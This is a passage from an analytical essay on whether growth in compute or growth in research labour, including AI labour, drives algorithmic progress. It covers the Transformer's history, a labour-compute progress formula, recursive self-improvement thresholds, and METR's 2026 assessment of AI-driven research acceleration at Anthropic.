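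It is harder to tell whether small experiments can predict which methods will do well in large ones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Such forecasts are easier for one familiar method than for a comparison of two. Gundlach's extrapolation from small Transformers and LSTMs, for example, is very uncertain.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has objected to Josephson that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few laboratories can afford experiments at full scale. Josephson answers that experiments considered small today use far more compute than they once did. A hundred H100s running for a week can do about 6 × 10²² FLOP, 1,500 times as much as the experiments in the Transformer paper used. A company with thousands of GPUs can run many such tests at once and pick out the methods that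 improve with scale.

This is a good reason to think that compute helps in the search, but it does not show that finding the Transformer required that advantage. Compute probably helps more with ordinary improvements than with historic ones. A twentyfold gain is obvious from a single run, but a 10% improvement is easy to confuse with random variation between runs, so finding one takes repeated runs and therefore more compute.

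### Did the ideas wait for machines?

Several groups have sometimes reached the same idea soon after it became practical, as we would expect if hardware determined when ideas appeared. This happened with Highway and residual networks, with the two teams that trained networks to predict Go moves in 2014, and with Song and Ermon, who separately arrived at nearly the same method as diffusion. These coincidences do not show that hardware was the cause, because the groups also shared recent ideas. For example, Highway and residual networks both addressed a problem that people met only after they had learned to train networks with twenty layers.

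Other ideas appeared long before anyone could show how useful they were. Backpropagation and convolutional networks needed GPUs, which came decades later. Sanderson and colleagues trace mixture of experts to 1991, about thirty years before it became important in language models. It needed methods for balancing the experts and, above all, ways to spread them across many chips. The 2015 diffusion model also took years to prove useful, but mainly because it needed a better loss and better network designs.

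Batch normalization, Adam and residual connections came years after computers were powerful enough to develop them. The Transformer is a less clear case. At the speed of the two graphics cards Krizhevsky used in 2012, the smaller model in the 2017 paper would have taken about 40 days to train, if it had fitted into their memory, and all the paper's experiments would have taken about 16 months.

Finding a method, however, may take far more compute than running it, because a researcher who doesn't yet know the formula for a residual block may need hundreds of failed runs before one succeeds. A CPU running continuously for a year could have trained the 110-layer residual network about 40 times, and Krizhevsky's graphics cards could have trained it more than 2,000 times.

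Forethought adds that more compute makes scale-dependent ideas easier to recognise. Suppose nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, and somebody then built a very poor one. At today's scale, it might be only 100 times more efficient than an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, but that gain would still be too large to overlook. In a small test, the same poor version might have lost to a carefully tuned LSTM. Growth in compute therefore probably helped people discover some ideas sooner, even when older machines could have run them.

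### More researchers, the same compute

These questions matter in practice now that AI systems do some of the research. A company could soon have many times more research labour, human or artificial, without many times more chips. How much faster would it find new methods?

A common way to estimate this treats labour L and experiment compute E as two inputs that partly substitute for each other. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

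rate of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

With ten times the labour and the same compute, progress is 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. Doubling the rate through labour alone takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much labour. In a July note, METR (2026), a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, also guessed that AI would have to speed up researchers 3.5 times to double overall progress. A fivefold cut in compute with the same people would halve the rate.

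The exponents are assumptions. If labour and compute are strong complements, meaning each is nearly useless without the other, extra researchers soon lack the compute to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that an attempt to measure how strongly the two complement each other, using their relative prices, was inconclusive.

AI systems that do research also use compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. When chips are scarce, a chip running an AI researcher can't be used for an experiment. The returns to more AI labour may also fall quickly. METR's researchers had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, where each 1% gain in speed takes roughly $2,500 of human contributors' time. The agents found some speedups for less than that, but their progress levelled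 off after a few thousand dollars.

The economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculated when better AI would speed up research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or training compute. They measure ability on Epoch AI's index, and multiply three quantities:

- Software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the return to research effort is about 1.
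- Each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index.
- Each point on the index raises effective research effort by some fraction x, which nobody has measured directly.

Acceleration sustains itself if 1 × 6.5 × x is more than 1, so x, the speed-up per point, has to exceed about 15%. As a check, the economists used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from AI. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the speed-up was near zero. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point brought a speed-up of about 9%, which is below the threshold. The economists consider the fourfold figure too high, but they also think the return per point is rising.

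The calculation assumes that an improvement in efficiency is worth the same at every scale. If gains depend on scale, fixed compute could stop progress altogether. The same paper illustrates the extreme case with a formula in which ability equals T × min(A, T), where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing.

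However, researchers might have found so many methods that favour large runs because they had more and more compute. A company with fixed compute would have a reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university groups already do. We cannot settle this from the history of the Transformer, because nobody has made a serious, well-funded attempt to find the best methods for a fixed amount of compute.

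Forethought argues that scale-dependence could either lower or raise estimates of future progress at fixed compute. It lowers them because the measured rate of past progress depended on growing compute budgets, and progress at constant compute was slower. But the past is also a worse guide, because each new level of compute may open up methods that were useless below it, and there may be many more of these at 10²⁷ or 10³² FLOP than at earlier levels. If compute stopped growing only after reaching such a level, a large number of researchers might still have a lot to find.

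The first half of this argument is based on measurements, though it extrapolates far beyond them to large budgets. The second half relies mostly on analogies, such as a scaled-up primate brain producing abilities that no other primate has. I therefore expect a company that has just stopped buying chips to progress more slowly than the historical rate, unless its research labour grows enormously.

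### Anthropic in 2026

The best available test of the effect of adding much more research labour is at Anthropic, where AI systems now do a large part of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on an eleven-week investigation, with access to some internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models.

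METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If experiment compute were a hard limit on research, one would expect signs of it here.

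In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress in ability comes from software and training compute, so if only software sped up, its pace must have more than doubled. For example, if software had supplied half of the earlier progress, it would now have to advance three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, researchers' effective labour must then have risen by the square of that, or four to nine times.

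Cotra's best guess is about a tenfold speed-up, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. Cotra adds that a tenfold speed-up is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes, which helps far more than hiring ten times as many people, since large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. A company whose researchers suddenly work much faster has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out. In Greenblatt's formula, the rate of progress doubles if labour and experiment compute both double, or if labour alone rises 3.5-fold. Once Tadepalli allows for growth in experiment compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. On that estimate, extra compute would explain part of Anthropic's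 faster progress, although the added chips would have helped much less without faster researchers to use them.

Outsiders cannot yet decide between the two estimates. METR disclosed that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the removed parts include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public version therefore gives no figures for how much experiment compute Anthropic's researchers used or how much more they could have used.
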